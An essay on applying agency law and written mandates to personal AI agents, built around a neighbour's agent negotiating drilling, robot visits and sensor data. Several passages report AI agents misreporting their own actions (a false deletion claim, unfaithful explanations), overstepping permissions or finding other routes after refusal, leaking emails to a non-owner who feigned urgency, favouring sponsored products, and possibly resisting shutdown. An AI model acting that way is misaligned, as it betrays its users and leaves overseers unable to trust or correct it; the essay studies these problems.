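An agency relationship begins when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. The control need not be close. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), which draws lessons from agency law for the makers and regulators of AI agents, cites the Restatement's remark that no agent is an automaton who carries out commands perfectly. Maya has enough control if she can give her agent new instructions whenever she likes, even if she rarely does.

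The agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that she wants it to take this step now. Maya's rule allows at most two weekday evenings a week, until 20:00, for at least £40 each. If the contractor asks for Tuesday from 18:00 to 19:30 at £45, the request fits the rule, so her agent has actual authority to accept. But suppose the agent handles her messages, and that morning she wrote to a friend that she had a migraine. It can no longer reasonably believe that she wants drilling at six, although the rule still permits it. Under the Restatement, authority can end when circumstances have changed so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. An agent therefore has to consider more than whether a request fits a standing consent.

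Nobody can spell out every detail, so an agent's actual authority includes implied authority to do what the task reasonably requires. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. If it spends $150, it has probably exceeded its authority and owes her the extra $50. By the same reasoning, Maya's agent could let the contractor start at 17:50, but it couldn't treat permission to drill as permission to knock down a wall. Where an instruction leaves real doubt, the law sometimes requires the agent to ask the principal.

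Apparent authority covers cases where an agent lacks permission to act, but the other side reasonably believes it has permission because of something the principal said or did. Suppose Maya tells the contractor to settle everything about the noise with her agent, but privately limits the agent to granting two evenings a week. The agent mistakenly grants a third. Because the contractor never heard about the limit, the grant binds Maya, even though she never agreed to a third evening. He would have no case if he had relied only on the agent's assurance that it could grant three, because an agent can't create authority by claiming to have it.

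A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it afterwards. If the agent sells a Saturday evening, which Maya's rule excludes, and she finds out and keeps the £45, the law treats the deal as authorised from the start. She has to know the material facts when she does this, so keeping the money believing it was for Friday wouldn't count. She can't keep the payment and refuse the hours, and she has to ratify before the contractor backs out.

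In return for this power over the principal's affairs, the agent owes duties to her. The duty of loyalty forbids it to profit from its position, help the other side, or use her confidential information for anyone else. Maya's agent would breach this duty by taking a commission from the contractor, even if £45 was a fair price, or by telling him that she would accept £40. Agency law prohibits both acts, but Critch's formulas do not account for either.

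The duty of obedience requires the agent to follow Maya's lawful instructions. If she has ruled out Thursdays and the contractor offers £90 to work one, the agent can't accept just because she would probably like the money. But it also has a duty to pass on facts she would want to know, so it must tell her about the offer. An assistant that followed this second duty would have told Maya about the evening slots it was turning down while she worked nights.

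Agency law also treats the principal as knowing whatever her agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's job, even if the agent never tells her. Suppose the contractor's agent mentions that the drilling will shake the shared wall, and Maya's agent accepts without telling her. If the shaking brings down a shelf of plates, she can't complain that nobody warned her. The rule keeps people from avoiding inconvenient facts by sending someone else to hear them.

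The adverse-interest exception applies only when an agent works against its principal and solely for itself or someone else. That excludes what may be the most common kind of capture, in which the agent also serves its principal. If Maya's agent hid the warning to earn its provider a commission but also got her £45, a court might well still treat her as warned. Even a wholly disloyal agent's knowledge counts against her if this is necessary to protect a contractor who dealt in good faith, though a contractor who paid the commission himself could hardly claim that protection. Imputed knowledge is a legal fiction that can help decide who pays for the plates, but it probably can't make Maya's consent informed as the GDPR requires.

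Maya's agent might also hand part of the job to other software, such as a service that specialises in haggling. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that she accepts this, or in an emergency when it can't reach her. An evening of drilling isn't an emergency, so Maya would need to have shown that she accepted the use of subagents. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt asks whether a software subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal, who usually knows least. If the haggling service reported only to Maya's agent, it could trade away her Thursdays without her seeing the exchange.

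### Contracts without a legal agent

None of this applies directly to Maya's software. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent under the common law, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Legislators found a separate way to bind people to the agreements their software makes.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted in some form, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 14 provides that two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. The official commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. It also notes that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously,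 and it leaves courts free to read the definition accordingly.

So if the two agents agree at three in the morning on Tuesday's drilling, Maya and the contractor can have a contract before either wakes up. The Act gives Maya little protection against her own agent's errors. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes undo it if the program gave them no chance to correct it. If Maya's own program makes the error, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The Act also covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings, which may exclude a favour between neighbours.

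UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A party can't get out of a contract merely because no human reviewed it. But the other side can't rely on an action that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. If Maya's agent sells five evenings at £40 and then drops a zero and sells one for £4, the contractor could hardly claim he thought she intended the lower price.

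Courts and tribunals have dealt with similar disputes without these texts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong advice, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side knew of the other's mistake, the judges looked at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. That approach suits a program that follows fixed steps. Nobody writes down in advance what a language model will accept, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine if Maya's agent made such a deal.

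These rules establish that a contract can exist and whose contract it is, but not whether Maya consented to the crossing, and the law sometimes separates the two questions. In *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club* (1913), a racecourse turned away a man who had a ticket. The US Supreme Court held that he could sue for breach of contract but had no right to force his way in. By that reasoning, if Maya's agent sold a robot visit and Maya bolted the door, she might owe the contractor money, but he couldn't send the robot in. The GDPR similarly requires a written request for consent to use personal data to be clearly distinguishable from the other terms in the document.

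Contract law can reasonably give little weight to what Maya had in mind, because courts mostly judge how her conduct looked to the other side, and the usual remedy is money. An intention inferred from her use of a machine may be a fair reason to make her pay, but it is poor evidence that she wanted a robot in her hallway.

### An agent that nobody can sue

The statutes bind Maya to the contractor, but they give her agent no duties towards her, and agency law can't easily fill the gap because an AI system isn't a legal person. Kolt describes an apparent but incomplete consensus on this among lawyers. The Restatement's comment applies only "at present", and its drafters cited a single article in support and none of the earlier scholars who disagreed. Matthew Scherer, a later critic, argues that agency law already expects agents to be intelligent, to use discretion and sometimes to defy their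 instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White propose a sliding scale, on which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks almost the reverse, that agency law stops being useful just when a system acts beyond its user's direction, because the doctrine then presumes that the agent itself is responsible.

The Restatement treats the power to bind a principal separately from the duties that usually come with it. A child can make a contract that binds the adult who sent her, even if she is too young to owe an adult agent's duties. So software doesn't need to be a person to give consent that binds Maya. But if a human assistant granted a third evening without authority, Maya could recover her losses from the assistant. She couldn't recover them from her software, because it has no money and no obligations.

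Whether Maya loses much because an AI agent owes her no duties depends on what the agent decides. If it relays her decision or applies a precise rule, she loses little, because it is close to a pen, and her signature is valid even though a pen owes her no duties. The duties matter more when the agent has discretion over consent, because loyalty is supposed to guide its choices where her instructions run out. An agent with discretion and no duties has a power over her that agency law was designed to prevent.

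### Rewards, supervision and punishment

A legislature could give AI agents duties, but Kolt's main argument is that the usual ways of enforcing them work badly on software. Principals motivate human agents to behave well with a share of the profits or the threat of a penalty. An AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money. We could build one that did, but as Matthew Oliver points out, it would then have interests of its own that could conflict with its principal's, which is the kind of conflict agency law exists to control.

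Software also often fails through incompetence, which a bonus can't fix. Agency law imposes a duty of care, measured against what a competent agent in the same line of work would do. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, objects that AI agents have no such line of work. No licensing exams or malpractice cases show what a careful AI agent does, and benchmarks only rank models. Kolt adds that if the law demanded more of specialised agents than of general ones, large companies might leave the specialised ones to smaller firms with fewer resources to make them safe.

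An AI agent makes so many decisions, so quickly, that a person who checked them all would lose the benefit of delegating. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways. Punishment would do little to deter an AI agent, since it has no savings, freedom or professional reputation to lose. The principal can still dismiss it, unless switching it off would be too disruptive or it resists.

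This argument is weaker for Maya, who can uninstall her agent without much loss, than for a company that runs its business on agents. Threats also matter so much with human agents partly because nobody can inspect their thinking or test their decisions beforehand. Kolt acknowledges that software can keep a detailed record of what it does, and that researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on people. The law can still put pressure on the companies behind the agents, which have money and reputations to protect.

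The records have limits, though. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had actually influenced their answers. They also describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the session it was working from, and it apparently didn't distinguish between the two. If Maya asked her agent whether it had told the contractor her minimum price, it might say no and sound sincere even if it had.

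### Many makers, one agent

Agency law assumes that an agent owes undivided loyalty to a principal. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents don't fit this model because several parties shape what they do. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer builds the software around it, and the user types the instructions. The companies behind an AI agent can change how it reasons, through training and through instructions the user never sees, which a contractor bribing a human assistant could not do. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models as shopping advisers, in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

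Outsiders can also influence an agent, since the model processes its user's instructions and a stranger's message in the same way. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone who wasn't their owner presented the request as urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner first but complied without asking.

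But human agents are less single-minded than this contrast suggests. An estate agent works for a firm that trains her and sets her targets, and a lawyer owes duties to the court as well as to the client. As Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, the law treats each principal-agent relationship separately. It also lets an agent act for several principals if they all give informed consent. Complete loyalty would also be dangerous. An AI agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to please Maya might threaten the contractor if she told it to. Cheong and colleagues borrow the term "AI henchman" for such an agent. Kolt wants agents to consider wider interests as well, which would help the family upstairs.

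It matters to Maya whether the other parties have a stake in her particular decision. A provider's ban on threats applies to every negotiation, whoever benefits. But if the provider tells the agent to favour contractors who pay commission, it has an interest in what she decides. The duty of loyalty has always been aimed at such interests. It still has meaning when several companies have built the agent, but it is harder to enforce because Maya can't see which of them gave which instruction.

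The provider may also supply the contractor's agent. Kolt raises the case of two agents from one company haggling over a price. A human broker who acted for both sides would need informed consent from each. Kolt considers it impractical to get that consent from the users of a popular system, who may number in the millions. For a single drilling deal, however, the provider would only have to ask two people.

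### Rooms and data

Agency law concerns the power to change a principal's legal relations, such as what she owes and whom she can sue. It is relevant even to a physical event like a robot entering a hallway, because permission to enter changes a legal relation. Without that permission, the visit would be a trespass. The duty of confidentiality also covers many of the cases in which information leaves Maya's home.

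Agency law is a poor model for consent when approval comes after the act. Suppose the agent admits the robot on Monday without authority, and Maya approves on Tuesday. Ratification backdates her approval, so the visit is legally treated as authorized from the start. Yet on Monday nobody with the right to do so had let the robot in, and her later approval is closer to forgiveness than to permission. If later approval fully counted as consent, a contractor would have good reason to enter first and ask afterwards, when refusing could no longer keep him out. Backdating suits a sale, where the parties can settle up in money or reverse the deal, but it is a poor fit for entering a home or copying data.

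### When the other side's belief is enough

Apparent authority is the hardest doctrine to reconcile with consent, since it can bind Maya to a third evening she never agreed to. The rule protects the contractor, who can't see her private instructions. If every hidden limit could undo a deal, people would be reluctant to deal with agents. Maya chose to use one and told the contractor to rely on it, so it is fair that she bears the consequences of the misunderstanding. If consent is public behaviour, as Dougherty holds, she may even have consented.

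Courts have been more careful with intrusions into private rooms. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let police into a guest's room. The US Supreme Court held that only the guest, directly or through an agent, could give up his right to refuse the search, and it warned against stretching apparent authority to justify searches. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a woman who had moved out of a flat let police in with her key. The Court held that the entry could be lawful if the officers reasonably believed that she still had authority over the flat. It explained that such a belief can make a search reasonable even if it is mistaken, but does not mean that the occupant gave up his rights.

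That distinction would work for personal agents. If Maya's agent wrongly admits the robot, the contractor's reasonable belief could protect him from a claim for heavy damages. It shouldn't entitle him to keep the robot there once she objects, or to send it again.

It is also unclear who would hold the reasonable belief when both sides use software. The contractor may know nothing about the deal until the next day, and his agent may not have beliefs in the legal sense. A court could ask whether he reasonably relied on a system that checks authority the way his does. It might decide he did not if the system accepts any confident message, since most people now know that AI agents sometimes make false claims.

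### Agency law as a design guide

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept that rules for humans don't transfer directly to software. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for technical ways to meet it. Much online business already passes through application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed channels that one program uses to make requests of another. Through an API, an agent can do only what the receiving program accepts. If the contractor's booking system offered no slots after 20:00, Maya's agent couldn't sell him one, however badly it misunderstood her. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls may restrain an agent more effectively than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person.

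*AI Agents and the Law* also argues that current methods of training AI systems leave out loyalty. Developers commonly aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Maya's agent could do the same by accepting £45 from a contractor who had offered £80. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to make loyalty an explicit training goal, and to build agents that explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

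This is a good use of the law, and it avoids the argument about whether software can be a person. But loyalty is much harder to build than a closing time. A loyal agent has to work out what its principal would want in a situation she never described. Kolt remarks that translating this duty into software is, on some level, the AI alignment problem, which is how to build systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. A specification also gives Maya no remedy if the provider ignores it.

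### The provider as the legal agent

The provider is a legal person, has money and can change how the agent behaves, so it could carry the duties that the software can't. *Agents Aren't Agents*, apparently an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, considers this arrangement using the example of an invented literary agency whose software pitches authors' manuscripts to publishers. The software can't be a subagent, because a subagent would owe personal duties to the author and put the author's interests above the agency's. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible option is to make the agency the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

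For Maya, this would answer several of the objections. The provider wouldn't be allowed to take secret commissions from contractors, and she could sue if it did. It wouldn't matter much that punishment can't deter software, as long as it could deter the company. And if the company were responsible for all the code and any hidden instructions, Maya wouldn't need to prove which of them had cost her money.

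The weak point of agency law as a model is the contract that a user accepts when installing the agent. Courts generally let parties narrow an agent's duties by agreement, and providers write terms that users can't negotiate. *Agents Aren't Agents* contrasts this with professions in which a statute fixes some of the duties. California, for instance, requires talent agencies to have a licence and forbids them to split their fees with employers. Unless a legislature fixes similar duties for personal agents, a provider could accept the role of legal agent and disclaim most of its duties in the same contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* also warns that companies under threat of liability might discard their logs or divide a system between separate firms and countries, so that nobody could trace the fault.

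Oddly, the arrangement would also impute the provider's knowledge to Maya. If the provider had learned from other customers that this contractor always overruns, a court might treat her as having known it when her agent agreed, unless the provider owed those customers a duty to keep it secret. A rule would have to limit imputed knowledge to what the provider used, or should have used, in acting for her.

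Even with these flaws, the provider is the best available candidate for the duties. For an evening of drilling, this arrangement is good enough because the electronic-transactions statutes make the deal binding, the provider is liable for disloyalty, and a mistaken grant of consent leaves Maya with one loud evening. For the robot, the contractor should have to show that Maya agreed to the visit herself or that her agent had actual authority under terms she had set. His belief that the agent could speak for her might reduce what he owes, but it shouldn't authorize the visit.

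## Writing the limits of the agent's mandate

Before anyone can check whether Maya's agent had authority to admit a robot, she has to write down what it may do as well as what result she wants. Critch shows why with the example of an electrician who comes to do repairs in your home. The job has a goal, such as a working thermostat, and a scope, which is the part of the world the electrician may consider and use to reach that goal. He shouldn't sneak into your living room to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

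A scope limits how work is done as well as its result. Critch imagines an electrician who is fixing your thermostat and rigs it to email your mother from your account. He touches only electrical equipment, but the emails don't help with the repair. Even an email asking her to bring wire cutters, which might help, would overstep because your email account isn't his to use. A scope can also limit what the electrician thinks about, since some matters aren't his to consider. But Critch doesn't want people to police every small lapse, such as an electrician's harmless joke about a phone call he overheard.

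Maya's agent needs both a goal and a scope. Its goal might be to get a fair price for evenings she can put up with. Its scope could include her calendar and the contractor's messages but leave out her bank statements, even though they would help it predict what price she would accept.

A programmer might prefer to merge the goal and the scope into one score for the agent to maximise. Critch thinks this is a mistake. A large enough payment can outweigh any fixed penalty for going outside the scope. Suppose the agent's score is the payment in euros minus 100 for every hour of drilling after 22:00. While contractors offer about €40 an evening, the agent never accepts a late hour, so the penalty has the same effect as a ban. Then a contractor offers €250 to drill from 22:00 to midnight. The score is 250 − 200 = 50, so the agent accepts.

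People who work with agents have encountered the difference between permission and scope. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. Agents also tend to look for another way to complete a task after a user denies them permission. If Maya turned down the robot, an agent might let the contractor look round her flat through her own camera.

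### The fields of a mandate

A usable mandate has nine fields. One is the type of crossing, which is what passes the boundary, such as noise, a machine or humidity readings. Maya should name it by its effect on her, because technical names often hide the effect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) sorted the actions of software tools into categories that people without a technical background could recognise, such as spending money, deleting something and accessing private information.

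The counterparty is whoever receives permission, and the purpose is what the permission is for. If Maya lets in a contractor's robot to look for a leak, the contractor may not use its camera to value her furniture. The amount is how much she permits, whether in evenings, visits, readings or euros.

Duration covers how long each crossing may last and how long the mandate stays in force. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an open standard for payments by AI agents, lets a shopper approve constraints and leave her agent to buy something that meets them. It recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish the task.

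A mandate can require that the agent's actions be reversible. In a sample mandate from an earlier version of AP2, a shopper who wants "some cool red shoes in my size" accepts only shoes that she can return for a refund. Sensor readings cannot be returned in this way once they are released, so a mandate should treat any release of data as permanent.

Conditions on a permission are facts that must hold when the act it covers takes place. If Maya's permission for drilling lapsed whenever she was ill, her agent would not have to work out whether a rule that doesn't mention migraines still applies when she has one.

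The escalation field lists the requests that the agent must return to her. Garden Patch's *Delegated Decision Authority Spectrum*, a design note for software that stores a person's reasoning, sorts decisions into four zones: those the agent makes without asking, those it drafts for the person to approve, those only the person makes, and those a group makes together. A robot visit to a shared flat belongs in the last zone. The agent may never move a decision between zones on its own. The other side can also trigger escalation. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant who isn't sure he can supply what the shopper wants may require her to come back and confirm.

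An agent needs an explicit default for what to do when nothing in the mandate applies. The sample mandate for the red shoes leaves the list of merchants empty, which a program could interpret as any shop or no shop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order in which the agent applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and a person decides whatever is left.

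### Maya's mandate

Suppose Maya drops her earlier rule about two evenings a week and writes a full mandate, with prices in euros. She allows at most three evenings of drilling a month, for at least €40 each, and none after 22:00. Requests for robot entry go to her. The agent refuses all requests for sensor data, because she has decided that helping the contractor find a leak isn't worth sharing her readings. With one column for each type of crossing, the mandate looks like this:

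| Field | Evening drilling | Robot entry | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Any contractor working in the building | Anyone who asks | Nobody |
| Purpose | Building work | The task stated in the request | None |
| Amount | 3 evenings in any 30 days, counting all contractors together; at least €40 each | One visit per approval | None |
| Duration | Drilling stops by 22:00; permission expires after three months | The period Maya approves | Refusal stands until Maya changes it |
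| Reversibility | Maya can stop the drilling at any time | Maya can send the robot out, but can't undo what it has recorded | Nobody can recall copied data |
| Conditions | Maya isn't ill | Maya has seen what the robot will do and record | None |
| Escalation | When the agent has enough doubt that she would agree | Always | Never, but the agent reports each offer |
| Default | Answer "not yet" and tell Maya | Answer "not yet" and tell Maya | Refuse |

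If a contractor offers €45 to drill on Tuesday from 19:00 to 21:00, and nobody has drilled in the past month, the agent can accept. If he offers €400 to drill until 23:00, the agent has to refuse and report the offer to Maya.

She should also check that the agent has understood her. In AP2's documentation, the agent restates its interpretation of what to buy, and the shopper confirms it before leaving the agent to act. Maya's agent could likewise restate its mandate through examples for her to confirm, including a few near the limits. If it lists "Saturday at 08:00" among the requests it would accept, she will see that she hasn't specified when an evening begins.

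### Five ways to write a limit

Maya's mandate mixes several kinds of limit. One is an allow-list, which names what the agent may accept and excludes everything else. This protects her from things she never thought of. If the list mentions only drilling, for example, the agent won't agree to sandblasting. But it also won't agree to things she would have welcomed, such as a free repair to her window frame. Lists also go out of date. If a contractor on her list sells his firm, different people will come to her door under the same name.

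A prohibition, by contrast, names what the agent must refuse and leaves the rest open. It suits the few things that Maya never wants, but it works only if the agent recognises them. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories of action from their written descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11%, but 7% of the tools that should have been let through were then stopped or queried. Yan had picked many of the tools for being hard to classify, but nobody had disguised them, whereas a contractor who wants to know when Maya's flat is empty could disguise the question as a request for "scheduling information".

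Numerical budgets are the easiest limits to check. AP2's documentation gives the example of two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. Anyone who adds a new kind of constraint to AP2 must supply a fixed procedure for testing whether a purchase meets it. Ordinary code can't test a limit such as "a fair price" the way it can test a price cap.

A number also leaves out anything it doesn't count. An evening of drilling, for example, could mean ten minutes or four hours. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) discuss a finding by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that a strong reward for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will teach to the test. If the provider trains Maya's agent to collect as many euros as possible, the agent will probably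 favour the loudest evenings her rules allow, because those are worth most to contractors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a weaker reward for the measurable part of the work can give a better result overall.

If the contractor can check a price limit, he can also read it. Once he knows that Maya's minimum is €40, he has little reason to offer €60. AP2 keeps a shopper's budget in a separate payment mandate, which goes to the companies handling the payment and need not go to the merchant. Maya's minimum similarly needs to be kept from the contractor.

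A stated purpose covers cases that nobody listed. No sensible list of things an electrician mustn't do would mention sending emails through a thermostat, but a stated purpose of renovation rules it out. However, a purpose concerns what the contractor does later, which Maya's agent can't see when it answers, and he can describe almost any request as part of the renovation. A purpose is therefore useful for narrowing a permission that the other fields have already granted, but it is a poor basis for granting one on its own.

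Learned preferences take the least effort from Maya, since the agent infers them from her past choices. They can capture things she would never think of writing down, such as her dislike of noise on the evening before a presentation. But they come from past situations, and Yan cites research with simulated users in which a rule based on one decision didn't necessarily suit a later one. Maya also can't read a learned preference the way she can read a sentence, and a court would struggle to decide whether the agent had exceeded it. Her agent can safely use what it has learned to choose among the evenings her written limits allow, but it shouldn't use learned preferences to go beyond those limits.

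### Three contractors and nine evenings

Maya's limit of three evenings a month protects her only if the agent counts evenings across all contractors. If the provider's software stores the limit separately for each contractor, then contractors working next door, in the flat below and on the stairwell can each take three evenings. Every grant is within the limit, but Maya has nine evenings of drilling. With k contractors and a limit of n evenings for each, she could get k × n evenings, and she has no control over how many contractors there are.

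The limit exists to protect Maya's evenings, so the agent should count every evening on which she hears drilling, regardless of which contractor is drilling. Keeping a single count also prevents a contractor from getting more evenings by asking again under another company's name. The wording of a limit often leaves unclear whether it applies separately or in total. Rida gives the example of an electronic document stating that "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y", which could mean €100 for each purchase or €100 altogether.

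AP2 deals with a narrower version of the problem. An agent that has presented a shopper's mandate to one merchant may not present another until it receives a rejection. Otherwise it could buy several pairs of shoes with permission to buy only one. This rule doesn't help a shopper who approves three separate mandates that she can afford individually but not together.

The choice of time period can produce the same error. If the limit applied to calendar months, contractors could drill on the last three evenings of May and the first three of June, six in a row, so the table uses "any 30 days". Simultaneous requests can also break the limit. If Maya has already had two evenings of drilling and three requests arrive in the same second, an agent that handles them in parallel may read the counter three times before updating it, and grant all three. It should reserve an evening before it replies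 to anyone.

With a shared counter, the first contractor to ask can take all three evenings at €40 and leave none for someone who would have paid €120. Maya could tell the agent to keep one evening back until the last week, but she might then earn nothing for it.

Counting works much less well for information, because separate disclosures can reveal more together than any one does alone. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries, which could let someone infer that the home is empty. They also describe an agent that gives its user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table. If the booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, the first restaurant still has the address. A limit on data therefore has to cover failed negotiations as well as completed deals. Maya refuses to share sensor readings, but if her agent readily accepts drilling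 on Tuesdays and haggles over every other day, the contractor may still guess that she is out on Tuesdays.

### When the agent should ask

Maya has given her agent some discretion over drilling, so it has to judge whether she would want it on a particular evening. Asking her would reduce the risk of a mistake, but it would also interrupt her. A simple rule weighs the two:

Ask when p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's answer differs from the one Maya would give with the relevant facts and time to think. L is the loss if it differs, and c is the loss from asking.

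Suppose a wrong yes would spoil a quiet evening that she values at €60, and she values the attention it takes to answer a question at €2. If she has an early flight the next morning, the agent might put the probability p that a yes would be wrong at 0.05. The expected loss is then 0.05 × €60 = €3, which is more than €2, so the agent should ask her. On an ordinary evening, p might be 0.02. The expected loss is then €1.20, so the agent should decide by itself. The dividing line is p = c/L, where c is the €2 value of her attention and L is the €60 loss, which gives one in thirty.

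One question can settle several decisions. Suppose the agent is unsure whether Maya still works during the day. The answer affects all three evenings, so the expected loss from guessing is 3 × €1.20 = €3.60, and the agent should ask. It can also lower c by choosing when to ask. If a request arrives at three in the morning and concerns next week, the agent can wait until breakfast to ask her.

The rule works for drilling because Maya can put a rough price on a bad evening and the agent can learn from it. The loss from robot entry is harder to estimate. It might be €50 if the robot only tracks dust into the hallway, or €50,000 if it films documents that a thief later uses. With p at 0.001, the expected loss is either 5 cents or €50. Under the rule, the agent should decide in the first case and ask in the second, but it has no good way to tell which estimate to use. The formula also leaves out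 what Maya gains by waiting. Until she answers, she can still say yes or no, but once the robot has recorded the inside of her flat, she can't undo the recording.

Some losses also can't be given a value. If an agent predicted Maya's answers perfectly, p would be zero, and under the rule it would never ask her anything, including whether a robot may come in. But a correct prediction isn't permission. The rule can only govern decisions she has already handed over, and it can't determine which ones she should hand over. Her mandate therefore requires the agent to refer every robot request to her, without any calculation.

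The agent also has to estimate p itself. Jenkins and colleagues note that AI agents struggle to recognise the limits of their own competence, and a disloyal agent could have a reason to underestimate p. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an advanced system's willingness to seek human input could show that it shares a person's aims, since a system with different aims loses more when she corrects it. They warn that the number of questions would be a poor signal, because the system could ask often about matters on which it already agrees with her and act alone on the others. Maya's agent might consult her ten times about start times without mentioning that the contractor pays the agent's provider a commission.

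### Approving out of habit

The rule also depends on Maya thinking before she answers. If she is distracted and gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking reduces the expected loss by only about (p − q) × L. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.03, that is 0.02 × €60 = €1.20, which is less than the €2 cost of asking, so the question is no longer worthwhile. q is likely to rise as the agent sends more questions.

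Researchers call this consent fatigue or approval fatigue, and users of coding agents report it often. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports about agents working with people's files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

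Commercial products don't offer a good alternative to constant prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the usual alternative was to have a language model review the agent's actions, and that the user may have little or no control over this review. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, observe that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do. A safer method is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of prompts in its coding agent by 84%, though it works only if the sandbox's limits are set correctly. Wang, Li and Tian also discuss screening each action according to its risk, which resembles p × L > c. They found no commercial product that used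 this method, although it is the only one whose proponents claim both low fatigue and high security.

But fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action, a second saw only the actions that a language model had flagged, and a third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who judged every action, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3%. Overall, their rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach.

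Part of that gap may arise because participants who chose "never" for private data got no prompts about it, which left the more permissive ones to answer. Yan accepts that the experiment can't explain the difference. But the rule-writers also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, and who saw the prompts can't easily account for that. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or may not have been thinking very hard. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so Maya's own sense of control would be poor evidence that her mandate works. The study used a short, scripted day with no real money or data at stake, so it can't show what people do after months of real requests.

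"Ask" puts off the decision until a moment when Maya may be busy. She should choose "yes" or "never" wherever she already knows her answer, as she has done with sensor data, and save her attention for the robot. The agent should ask her in plain words whether a robot may spend 30 minutes in her kitchen and film while it is there. If she doesn't reply, the agent should pause, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

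### Why every mandate has gaps

However carefully Maya writes her mandate, contractors will ask for things it doesn't cover. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why nobody can write one. People can't imagine every situation, and describing all the ones they can imagine would take too long. Some facts, such as whether a noise was unbearable, are impossible to put into clear words or prove to a court. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or because a term would reveal something they want to hide. Maya might leave out a rule about the evenings when her new partner visits, since it would reveal the relationship to her provider.

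Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of the reward functions that define what AI systems pursue. They regard errors in these functions as routine and largely unavoidable, even when engineers are careful. Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it. She knows that the contract has implied terms from law and custom, and that she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke the vase.

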